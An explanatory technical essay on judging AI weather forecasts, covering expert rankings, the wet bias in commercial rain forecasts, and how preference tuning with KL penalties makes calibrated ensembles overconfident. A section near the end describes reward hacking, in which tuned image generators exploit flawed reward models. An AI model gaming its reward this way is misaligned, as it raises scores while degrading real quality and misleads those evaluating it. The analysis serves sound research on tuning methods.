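In *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023) asked experts to rank forecasts both with and without seeing the outcome. NowcastNet predicts rain up to three hours ahead. One network predicts how the rain will move and change in intensity, following a simplified equation for how rain is carried along. A second network then adds fine detail, and is rewarded in training when its output resembles real radar.

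The China Meteorological Administration invited senior meteorologists from across the country, and 62 completed the study. Each compared anonymous forecasts from NowcastNet and other systems, including PySTEPS and DGMR, for 15 randomly chosen cases of extreme rain in the United States and China. The table shows how often they ranked NowcastNet first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Events | Outcome shown | Outcome hidden |
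|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.8% (72.1–79.3) | 71.9% (66.6–76.8) |
| China | 67.2% (63.1–71.1) | 64.4% (58.9–69.7) |

Hiding the outcome made little difference. Experienced meteorologists may be able to recognise the better model from the forecasts and the preceding radar, or they may have preferred the more realistic maps in both conditions. NowcastNet's overall popularity is consistent with either explanation, because it had both the most realistic power spectrum and the best critical success index for heavy rain (calculated with some tolerance for displacement).

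Separating them requires checking, case by case, whether an expert's choice before the event predicts the choice after it. Averages can't show this. If experts choose NowcastNet 76% of the time with the outcome and 72% without it, both choices will be NowcastNet in 55% of cases even if the two are unrelated. Kain and colleagues did compare individual cases, and found the same stable average preferences with almost no ability to pick the better forecast on a given day.

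NowcastNet beat several systems, including DGMR. Zhang and colleagues say that DGMR's storms fade too quickly in forecasts of extreme rain more than an hour ahead, and some Met Office experts had already noticed that its heavy rain weakened by 90 minutes. Ranking first shows only that a model beat the other models compared, on the events chosen.

### Ratings at the Hazardous Weather Testbed

Forecasters in Norman still hold experiments each spring, now at the US government's Hazardous Weather Testbed. In 2025, participants rated seven-day forecasts from five AI models of global weather by comparing them with the best later estimate of the actual weather, on a web page that hid the models' names (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*). They also rated the conventional global models of the US weather service and ECMWF.

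The AI models started from either American or ECMWF data. With American data, participants rated Pangu-Weather highest, and they rated every AI model except Microsoft's Aurora above the conventional American model. With ECMWF data, they rated AIFS highest and most of the others about the same as ECMWF's conventional model. Aurora produced much smoother maps with weak winds whichever data it started from, and participants marked it down.

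Aurora might have ranked higher by squared error. But participants did not simply reward detail, since all five AI models were deterministic, a type that tends to blur. Harrison and colleagues also had participants compare two sets of GraphCast forecasts, and the set that started from ECMWF data got better ratings for the position and strength of large weather systems. Since both sets came from the same network, its visual style can't explain much of that preference, although the other set tended to have weaker jet streams.

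The 2026 experiment included AI forecasts of severe weather three to seven days ahead. According to OpenSnow's *StormNet Ranks First Outperforming Google and Other Models*, the company's StormNet model received the highest average rating for each of the five days, ahead of models from Google DeepMind, the University of Oklahoma and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Such ratings are useful for choosing a product that forecasters want to use. Checking whether a model's probabilities are right requires a separate comparison with how often severe weather occurred.

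### The wet bias

People usually welcome a dry day after a forecast of rain, but unexpected rain ruins their picnics. A forecaster who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, and this is a common explanation for the "wet bias" of American commercial forecasts.

The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts did overstate the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months from November 2004. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. This gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 in the cooler months.

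A short calculation shows how an audience could cause such a bias. Suppose viewers' annoyance equals the Brier score, but counts k times as much when it rains. If the true chance of rain is q, the stated probability p that causes the least annoyance is

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

With k = 1, forecasters do best by reporting the chance of rain they actually believe. With k = 4.3, they do best by reporting a 5.5% chance as 20%, the same exaggeration that Bickel and Kim found. Viewers who mind unexpected rain about four times as much as unexpected sunshine would therefore reward this exaggeration.

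But a general wish to please viewers doesn't explain The Weather Channel's forecasts well. The same viewers would also want to hear 50% when the true chance was only 19%, yet its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, which they learned about from a meteorologist at the company. Forecasters there adjusted the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all of those values as nearly equivalent. In a later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim again attribute the channel's performance to its "forecasting policies and tools".

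The wet bias is therefore weak evidence that audiences distort forecasters' probabilities, although the calculation shows how they could. It is stronger evidence that people can produce miscalibrated numbers unintentionally if they choose what sounds right and a program turns their choices into probabilities. It also shows why consistency is hard to check from outside, since readers cannot tell from the published 20% whether the forecaster believed 20%, 5% or "a slight chance of a shower". Brooks and Doswell (1996) likewise said they could not assess consistency in their study of forecasts and observations.

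Human editing still helped. Forecasters rarely changed the forecasts for seven or more days ahead, and those were much worse calibrated. In its eight-day forecasts, the software gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Its eight- and nine-day forecasts were less accurate than the long-term average. Longer forecasts are harder, so they should use less extreme probabilities, but they need not be worse calibrated.

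### What experts notice

Expert judgement is most useful for finding faults that common scores do not measure. For example, shuffling an ensemble's members separately at each pixel produces speckled maps but leaves the average CRPS unchanged. A meteorologist would reject these maps at a glance, and would also notice a storm line that breaks into square blocks or a shower that jumps 50 km between frames.

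Ravuri and colleagues found that two common scores barely reflected the differences that led 93% of experts to choose DGMR's forecast of showers over eastern Scotland. They point out that meteorologists developed these scores for models that already produced physically plausible weather. A neural network can do well on such a score by making its forecasts less plausible.

Experts can also recognise useful information in a forecast that gets details wrong. EtaKF's midnight run on 1 May 2001 missed that the storms would form in two separate areas, but showed that they would start early along the southern part of the front. That was probably the most important information in the forecast for someone deciding whether to issue a storm warning.

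Kain and colleagues also worried that developers were being misled by scores, because newer models tended to be smoother although forecasters preferred detail. They wanted to use the ratings to calibrate better scores, and suggested asking experts to rate errors in timing, position and coverage separately. Separate ratings would be more informative than a single preference, because a developer could see whether forecasters preferred a model for putting the storm in the right place or for depicting it well.

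### When a ranking contains information about accuracy

Suppose, as before, that storms turn north 70% of the time after a certain radar pattern. Experts compare two equally realistic maps, one with the storm turning north and one with it turning south. If they can see which way the storm actually turned, they prefer the north-turning map in about 70% of comparisons, so a large collection of rankings reflects the right frequency.

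Suppose storms turn north more often than south. Experts who know exactly how often each happens, but can't see the outcome, will choose the north-turning map every time. Each choice is sensible, but their rankings together don't show that storms sometimes turn south. Experts who don't know which turn is more common have to guess or choose the map that looks better.

Rankings made before the outcome is known can still contain some information about accuracy. The last hour of radar rules out many forecasts, such as one in which a storm crosses a whole region in ten minutes, and an expert may know that a certain kind of storm line usually speeds up. This knowledge should help less as the forecast gets longer and more outcomes become possible. When several realistic maps are about equally likely, people can rank them only by how they look.

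Experts' rankings don't test calibration even when the experts know the outcome. Suppose storms turn north 70% of the time, and experts compare a map from a calibrated generator with one from a generator that always predicts a northward turn. They choose the map with the right direction. The maps agree in 70% of comparisons, which are ties. In 21%, the calibrated generator predicts a southward turn but the storm goes north, so the experts choose the overconfident generator's map. In only 9% does the calibrated generator correctly predict a southward turn and get chosen. The experts therefore prefer the overconfident generator more than twice as often, even though they judge every map correctly.

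## What does preference tuning do to a calibrated forecast?

In the previous section's last example, experts judged every map correctly but still chose the overconfident generator more than twice as often as the calibrated one. Training on such choices changes the model's probabilities, and in simple cases we can calculate the new probabilities exactly.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods assume that people choose between two outputs according to the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chance that people prefer a to b is

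P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

How often people choose each output depends only on the difference between the rewards. They choose each one half the time if the rewards are equal, and choose output a 75% of the time if its reward is higher by 1.1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these percentages, so we can't tell from comparing forecasts for one case whether all of them are bad.

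Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons, or use a computed score as the reward. They then adjust the generator to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ original).

The KL divergence is the average of log(tuned probability / original probability) over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the tuned model often produces outputs that the original rarely did. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that including it keeps the model close to outputs on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

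### Without the penalty

Let π(x) be the probability that the generator draws map x, and let R(x) be that map's average reward over the outcomes that could follow. Developers know what happened on each past date, but the network sees only the earlier radar maps, so it can only learn which maps earn high rewards on average. Then

expected reward = Σ π(x) R(x).

Expected reward is linear in the generator's probabilities, so a generator maximises it by always drawing the map with the highest average reward. The probability score favoured forecasts with almost no spread for the same reason. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

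Under a strictly proper score, by contrast, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. No reward for single outputs can have this property unless the outcome is certain. Suppose one did, and the true chance of a storm is 30%. The storm map and the dry map would need the same average reward, because otherwise a generator could raise its expected reward by drawing the higher-scoring map more often. But then a generator that always draws the storm map would do as well as one that draws it 30% of the time, so the true distribution would not be the only best forecast.

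### With the penalty

The KL penalty makes each further shift of probability more expensive, so the generator stops at a mixture:

tuned(x) = original(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into

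β log Z − β × KL(tuned ‖ the distribution above).

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when the tuned model matches that distribution exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this distribution as an exponential tilt of the original model, so "tilted distribution" is a convenient name for it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

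The tilted distribution equals the original only if every map the original model can produce has the same reward. So if the original model already gives the true probabilities, tuning it with a reward that differs among those maps will worsen its expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. This is true for every β, although the effect may be too small to matter when β is large.

### A reward for realism

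Suppose the true chance of a storm is 30%, and a calibrated generator draws storm maps 30% of the time. Judges who can't see the outcome prefer the storm map to the dry map in 75% of pairs, perhaps because it looks more like a real radar image. The reward gap between storm and dry maps is then log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of a storm by 3. The original odds are 3 to 7, so the new odds are 9 to 7, and the tuned model gives storms a 56% chance. The expected Brier score is (0.56 − 0.30)² + 0.21, or 0.28. This is worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%.

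| β | Tuned chance of a storm | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 30% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 0.70 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that two outputs become equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. Here that is 1.10/0.85, or 1.3. With any smaller β, the tuned model shows a storm more than half the time. They also analyse a penalty that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which many people expect to preserve variety better. By their formula, it would give storms a probability of 57% in this example instead of 56%.

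Each map from the tuned model can be as good as before, so nobody could find the fault by looking at a single map. If the judges' taste is the same every day, a 10% chance becomes 25%, a 30% chance becomes 56% and a 60% chance becomes 82%. The days stay in the right order of risk, so only the reliability part of the Brier score gets worse. A forecaster with a strong wet bias would produce similar numbers.

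People who rate pictures seem to like drama. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) tuned an image generator on 851,293 comparisons from users of a web application. Paid raters preferred the tuned model's images to the original's for 70% of the prompts in one benchmark. The most common shared taste was for energetic and dramatic images, although some people may prefer quieter ones. It isn't known whether meteorologists would judge storm maps the same way.

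A taste for the familiar would push the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a study of chatbots, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters found answers more helpful when an untuned language model considered them more probable. If such a preference adds α × log original(x) to the reward, the tuned probabilities are proportional to

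original(x)^(1 + α/β).

The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. Any positive α shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones. If α equals β, for example, a 30% chance of a storm falls to 16%.

### A reward for accuracy

Preference tuning can distort a calibrated forecast even when it rewards accuracy. Suppose the outcome y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator draws its forecasts x from the same curve. The reward is minus the squared error, −(x − y)². Averaged over outcomes, this is −x² − 1, so a forecast of 0 earns the highest average reward.

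The original density is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by the tilt, exp(−x²/β), gives another bell curve with mean 0 and variance β/(β + 2). With β = 2, the variance falls from 1 to 1/2.

| | Original | Tuned, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error of one member | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.564 | 0.578 |
| Outcomes inside the 90% range | 90% | About 75% |

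The typical member's squared error is 25% lower, but only because the members moved towards the mean, as in the earlier example of a shrunken ensemble. The CRPS worsens by just 2.5%, which would be easy to miss in a real test, but the range that should contain 90% of outcomes now contains only about 75%. With β = 0.5, it would contain only 54%.

Something similar happens when every comparison is judged correctly. Suppose again that storms turn north 70% of the time, and that a program checks each outcome and always picks the map with the right direction. North-turning maps win 70% of their comparisons with south-turning ones, so the reward gap is log(7/3). A calibrated generator already gives a northward turn odds of 7 to 3. With β = 1, tuning multiplies those odds by 7/3, which raises the probability of a northward turn from 70% to 84%.

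In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the model updates on evidence that its prior already contains. If the generator had started with no information about which way storms turn, and had drawn each direction half the time, the same tuning would have given exactly 70%. Tuning on the same comparisons can therefore calibrate a model that lacks this information, but can make an already calibrated model overconfident.

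### How training approaches the tilted distribution

A network can't multiply its probabilities by the right factor, because there are too many possible maps to list. In a policy-gradient method, developers instead draw a group of maps for one past case, give each a reward, and adjust the network to make maps with above-average rewards more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of the division, small preferences among nearly equal maps can have large effects. A group with rewards between 0.50 and 0.51 can change the network as much as a group with rewards between 0 and 1.

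*Beyond the Dirac Delta* splits each update into a pull from the reward and a push back from the KL penalty. For a map x, the two add up to

R(x) − β log(tuned(x)/original(x)).

When this quantity is the same for every map, shifting probability between maps can't improve the objective, and the model has reached the tilted distribution. But both parts come only from maps the current model draws. Once the model stops drawing south-turning storms, training gives it no signal to bring them back, so the model can end up narrower than the tilted distribution.

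In a simple test of this kind, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Since the rewards are equal, the tilted distribution keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one run ended up printing a single number, usually the 1 that the original model already favoured. The formula can explain a strong preference for 1 but not a run that settles on 2, so the training process itself seems to have removed some variety.

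Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the repeated drawing of new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the tilted distribution to find the reward that would produce a given tuned model:

r(x) = β log(tuned(x)/original(x)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it disappears from the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can then adjust the network directly until it fits the comparisons. For each pair with winner w and loser l, they try to maximise

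log σ( β log(tuned(w)/original(w)) − β log(tuned(l)/original(l)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the storm example with β = 1, the average over all pairs is highest when the tuned chance of a storm is 56%, the same answer as before. DPO is usually cheaper than policy gradients, but it has the same target.

When one output always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the best DPO solution gives the loser zero probability whatever β is. A program that ranks forecasts by a metric always picks the same winner for a given past date. The opposite choice appears in the training data only on other dates with similar radar maps. In practice, stopping training early may therefore limit the change to the network as much as β does. Xu's group tuned SynCast for at most 300 steps.

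A diffusion model needs a further step, because many different sequences of noise removal could have produced the same finished map, and nobody can add up all their probabilities. Wallace and colleagues instead add noise to the winner and the loser and measure how well the tuned and original networks estimate it. The loss falls when the tuned network's error, relative to the original network's, drops on the winner or rises on the loser. Because the loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, it can also fall when the network gets worse at both maps, as long as it gets worse faster at the loser. The method uses two approximations, so its result may not match the tilted distribution exactly.

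Xu and colleagues use this method for radar forecasts in two stages, first to reduce false alarms and then to raise the critical success index. In the second stage, the KL penalty measures distance from the first-stage model rather than from the model trained to imitate the archive, so it doesn't pull the model back towards the original probabilities. Another term, which preserves the first stage's preferences, moves the model further from those probabilities.

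### How much the KL penalty protects

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the tilted distribution gives some probability to everything the original could produce, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how small that probability can be. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two outputs that were equally likely before tuning more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In practice, a 50-member ensemble would never contain the less likely output, so forecasters would treat it as impossible.

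In experiments, image generators lost much of their variety even with a penalty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on the PickScore reward model. In the table, recall measures how much of the original model's range of images remains.

| Generator | Tuning | Reward | Diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
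| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Tuning cut diversity by 38% to 49%, and the penalty recovered little of it. A larger β would presumably have preserved more diversity but lowered the reward. The diversity measures also can't distinguish useful variety from bad images that tuning should remove. In a forecast ensemble, one could check which was lost by comparing the members with what happened.

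A small β can cause a further problem if the network can't represent the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. Ideally, tuning would remove the invalid outputs and keep the original proportions among the valid ones. If the network can't do that exactly, a small β favours whatever gives the highest share of valid outputs, and repeating a single valid output gives 100%. The argument predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The pressure towards repetition comes from the linear objective. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models often settle on a few solutions even when many others would earn nearly the same reward.

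Developers of image generators often see the penalty as a drawback. In tests for *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made training more robust to flaws in the reward but gave a worse balance of reward and diversity than the paper's new method without one. *GARDO* (2025) proposes penalising only outputs whose reward is untrustworthy. That approach makes sense when the goal is a good picture, but it would miss much of the problem with forecasts, because the accuracy reward in the bell-curve example was correct for every member and still made the ensemble overconfident.

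### Temperature and guidance

Users can also narrow a model's forecasts without any training. Many generators have a sampling temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 30% chance of a storm falls to 16%, and the variance of a bell curve halves. The accuracy reward with β = 2 therefore had exactly the same effect on the calibrated forecast as lowering the temperature to 0.5. In a model that builds a map from many tokens, users normally lower the temperature of each token separately, so the effect on whole maps is harder to predict.

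Guidance, a common setting in diffusion models, exaggerates the effect of the input. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the input and once without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference. With a guidance weight of w, the result is roughly proportional to

(probability given the input)^w × (probability without it)^(1 − w).

Suppose storms occur on 10% of all days, and today's radar raises the chance to 30%. A guidance weight of 1 leaves the forecast at 30%, and a weight of 2 raises it to 62%. If the radar had lowered the chance, a weight of 2 would have lowered it further. If a quarter of the variance in temperature is predictable, a weight of 2 would move the forecast mean 60% too far from normal and reduce the variance around it from 75% to 60% of the total.

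The effects of tuning and sampling temperature combine. A temperature of 0.5 would lower the original forecast of a storm from 30% to 16%, but if the realism reward has already raised that forecast to 56%, the same temperature raises it further, to 62%. Developers who compare a tuned model with the original therefore need to use the same sampling settings for both, or they may mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of the tuning.

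### When the reward model is wrong

The rewards so far have measured what they were supposed to, but a learned reward model makes mistakes, and tuning increases the share of outputs that it overrates. Suppose 1% of a generator's maps have a speckled texture, and the reward model overrates them by 5 units. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of a speckled map by exp(5), or about 148, so speckled maps make up 60% of the tuned model's output. With β = 2, they make up 11%. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in the reward.

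Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an image generator called Janus-Pro in four ways and tracked scores they had not used as rewards. Tuning on HPS, a model of human preferences, produced vivid, over-saturated images that matched the requested objects less well. Tuning on an object detector produced simple scenes that scored lower for beauty. Tuning on both was more stable but still biased. All four versions produced structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

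The reward models were poor at detecting these faults. Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one faulty one, and tested eight existing reward models on them. Counting ties as half, the models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time. The figure for HPS was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

On a separate benchmark, the HPS-tuned generator scored 0.45 for realism, compared with 0.36 for the original. Tuning can therefore improve the average image while making one kind of fault more common.

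A KL penalty seems to delay reward hacking more than it prevents it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image generators tuned with the penalty took longer to reach similar rewards than those tuned without it, but showed similar faults once they did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an earlier result for language models, in which an explicit penalty raised the score from the reward model at a given KL distance from the original model but did not improve the quality that the score was meant to measure.

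### When tuning helps

Real generators are never perfectly calibrated, so tuning may correct more errors than it adds. The table shows the effect of applying the same accuracy reward, with β = 2, to five starting models. In the first four rows, the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and none of the variance is predictable from the input. In the last row, a quarter of the variance is predictable, but the starting model does not use the input and issues the same broad forecast every day.

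| Original model | CRPS before | CRPS after | Inside 90% range before | Inside 90% range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.564 | 0.578 | 90% | 75% |
| Too wide (variance 2) | 0.584 | 0.569 | 98% | 82% |
| Too narrow (variance 0.25) | 0.610 | 0.622 | 59% | 54% |
| Centred 1 unit too high | 0.835 | 0.659 | 74% | 70% |
| Ignores the predictable part | 0.564 | 0.515 | 90% | 80% |

The CRPS improves in three of the five cases, by a lot when the original model was biased. In the last row, the model learns during tuning to use information it had ignored, which brings the CRPS most of the way to the best possible score of 0.489. Yet in every row, the tuned model's 90% range contains too few outcomes. A tuned model can therefore make better probability forecasts overall and still be overconfident, so an improved CRPS doesn't show that its spread is right.

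The result also depends on the strength of the tuning. With β = 4 instead of 2, the model that was too wide would end up with a variance of exactly 1. But developers would have to know how wide the original model was to choose this β, and a different variable or lead time might need a different β.

Tuning is also harmless, in principle, when the reward only removes impossible outputs. Suppose a generator draws storm maps 27% of the time, dry maps 63% and speckled maps 10%. If the reward is the same for storm and dry maps and very low for speckled ones, the tuned model draws storm maps 30% of the time and dry maps 70%. The ratio between them doesn't change, and both probabilities become correct. This works only if the reward is neutral between storms and dry weather. Judges asked to mark faulty maps would probably come closer to that than judges asked which map they prefer.

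Training a model to imitate examples can correct a spread that is too narrow or too wide. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models could be less or more varied than the texts they were meant to match, and that further training on examples moved them towards the right variety in both cases. Rewarding each ensemble member's accuracy only narrows the forecast around its best guess, so it suits the generative radar model poorly. That model's forecasts were already far too narrow before any tuning, with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.43.

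## What happened when weather models were tuned with rewards?

The formulas in the previous section describe training that runs to completion on a fixed reward. Real tuning runs are short and often combine several rewards, so only experiments can show how much tuning changes the forecasts.

Four teams have used rewards to tune models of the atmosphere. Xu and colleagues tuned SynCast, which forecasts radar maps up to three hours ahead. Sener and colleagues tuned FitzRoy, which forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. Li and colleagues tuned the global model WeatherCraft. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Align-DA*, tuned a model that estimates the current state of the atmosphere, which other models need as a starting point.

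All four teams used rewards that a program computes from past weather data. Nobody rated how realistic a map looked, so these experiments provide little evidence about rewards based on human judgment.

| System | Reward | Tuning method | Before-and-after results | Missing for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCast | False alarm ratio, then critical success index | DPO in two stages | Both rewarded scores | Change in CRPS, spread, power spectrum |
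| FitzRoy | Fractions skill score and frequency bias | Policy gradient | Several accuracy scores, frequency bias, power spectrum | Spread and CRPS of the rain maps |
| WeatherCraft | Critical success index for temperature extremes on land or at sea | Policy gradient (GRPO) | Rewarded score, error of single members | CRPS, spread, error of the ensemble mean |
| Align-DA (preprint) | Accuracy, 48-hour forecast error, balance between wind and pressure | DPO | All three rewarded qualities | CRPS, spread |

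The rewarded scores mostly improved, but none of the four comparisons includes the ensemble's spread or its CRPS before and after tuning. The teams could have measured both with little extra computation, because tuning already requires several outputs for the same past case. FitzRoy drew ten at a time, WeatherCraft eight and Align-DA 32.

### Fewer false alarms and more hits

Xu and colleagues first tuned on one score at a time. When they ranked frames by the critical success index (CSI) alone, the CSI kept rising but the false alarm ratio (FAR) got worse. Ranking by the FAR alone had the opposite effect. One would expect this, because the CSI can reward forecasting too much rain and the FAR can reward forecasting too little.

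Because of this conflict, SynCast was tuned in two stages. The first stage targeted the FAR because it is the less stable score. On a map with little rain, a few wrong pixels can change it a lot.

They tested the method on radar data from the United States, France and Hong Kong, and applied it to their own diffusion model and two existing ones, PreDiff and DiffCast. PreDiff generates the whole forecast through a random process, while DiffCast adds random variations to a deterministic forecast. The table shows the US results, averaged over six intensity thresholds.

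| Model | FAR | CSI | CSI on 16 × 16-pixel blocks | Approximate frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCast | 0.526 → 0.505 | 0.242 → 0.251 | 0.294 → 0.305 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| PreDiff | 0.590 → 0.577 | 0.248 → 0.258 | 0.306 → 0.294 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| DiffCast | 0.601 → 0.570 | 0.235 → 0.229 | 0.299 → 0.280 | 0.91 → 0.76 |

SynCast's FAR fell by 4.0% and its CSI rose by 3.7%. In France the changes were 1.3% and 2.5%, and in Hong Kong 0.8% and 3.7%. These changes are small, and the published tables have no confidence intervals.

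The last column does not come from the paper, but it follows roughly from the FAR and the CSI. If POD is the share of observed rain that the forecast hit, then

1/CSI = 1/(1 − FAR) + 1/POD − 1,

and the frequency bias is POD/(1 − FAR). (The formula is exact for one threshold and only approximate for averages over six.) DiffCast seems to have lowered its false alarms largely by forecasting less rain, which also cost it hits. SynCast and PreDiff forecast about as much rain as before, so they did not raise their CSI by exaggerating.

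An improvement in both scores still doesn't show that a model has learned more about the weather. In the earlier example with 100 grid cells, an honest draw had a CSI of 0.27 and a FAR of 57%. A map based on the same information, but with rain only in the 20 most likely cells, had a CSI of 0.38 and a FAR of 40%. A generator that starts from honest draws can therefore improve both scores by drawing its best guess more often, but its ensemble will then be too narrow.

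Blur is another possible route, because Xu and colleagues included the average of the generated sequences among the candidates. Suppose rain in the same 100 cells always has intensity 10. The average of many members then has intensity 6 in the 20 likeliest cells, 3 in the next 30 and 0.5 in the rest. At a threshold of 2, this blurred map shows rain in 50 cells and has an expected CSI of 0.40, well above that of a single member. At a threshold of 5, it shows rain in 20 cells and has a lower FAR than a single member. It does worse than a single member only at thresholds above 6, where it shows no rain.

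The paper doesn't report how often the average won or whether the tuned maps kept their fine detail, but the scores on coarser blocks give some indirect evidence. Blur helps a forecast's score most when small displacements count as errors, and averaging over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, about 48 km across, removes many of those errors. PreDiff's CSI rose on single pixels but fell on the blocks, which could be a sign of blurring. SynCast's CSI rose on both, and in Hong Kong it rose 3.7% on single pixels and 9.0% on the blocks, which is hard to explain by blur alone.

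Xu and colleagues report that SynCast, the finished model, has a CRPS of 0.0460 on the American data, compared with 0.0462 for SimVP, a deterministic model. That 0.4% advantage is surprisingly small. In a cell with a 30% chance of a fixed amount of rain, an ensemble with the correct probabilities has an expected CRPS 30% lower than the best single forecast. With a 5% chance of rain, it is 5% lower.

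The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that SynCast's ensemble conveys little about uncertainty. Tuning may not be the cause, since PreDiff and DiffCast, which had no preference tuning, scored 0.0463 and 0.0464 and also did no better than SimVP. A CRPS for SynCast before tuning would have shown whether tuning made the ensemble better or worse.

### Skill, luck and variety

Xu and colleagues observe that a generative model's scores vary with the random seed, and they want every run to do as well as the best ones.

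Some of that variation comes from faults that training can remove, such as predicting rain in an implausible place. The rest is luck, because even with a perfect model, the preceding radar data would not show which run will turn out right. Tuning therefore cannot make every run match the best one.

Tuning also depends on variety among the model's forecasts, which it may reduce. Xu and colleagues designed their base model to be as random as possible, because similar candidates give little to choose between. The average difference in score between winning and losing sequences was largest for PreDiff, followed by SynCast and then DiffCast, and the gains in CSI followed broadly the same order. Repeating this measurement on the tuned models would have given a rough idea of how much variety was left.

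The effect of tuning depends heavily on how training uses the winning forecasts. BeamVQ, an earlier system that Li and colleagues describe, generates several candidates, selects the best by scores such as the CSI, and trains the model on those. In principle, imitating winners can distort probabilities less than widening the gap between the probabilities of winners and losers. Suppose again that storms turn north 70% of the time and that a calibrated model draws several candidates for each past case. If a program picks a candidate with the right direction whenever one exists, the winners turn north 78% of the time with two candidates and 72% with eight. With many candidates, the share approaches 70% because the winners almost always match what happened.

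In the previous section, fitting the same correct judgements with a KL penalty of β = 1 raised the probability to 84%. But the effect of imitation can add up over repeated rounds. With only two candidates per case, each round makes the model slightly more likely to draw a northern candidate, until it draws no others.

### Better-placed rain with the same realism

FitzRoy has two decoders that make separate forecasts from the same encoded state of the atmosphere. The probability decoder gives the chance that hourly rainfall at any chosen place will fall within each of 401 ranges. The intensity decoder generates whole rain maps from tokens on a 1 km grid.

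Sener and colleagues first train the encoder and the probability decoder, using cross-entropy for the rain amounts. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score, which is best on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They then freeze the encoder, train the intensity decoder to imitate radar, and tune only that decoder with rewards.

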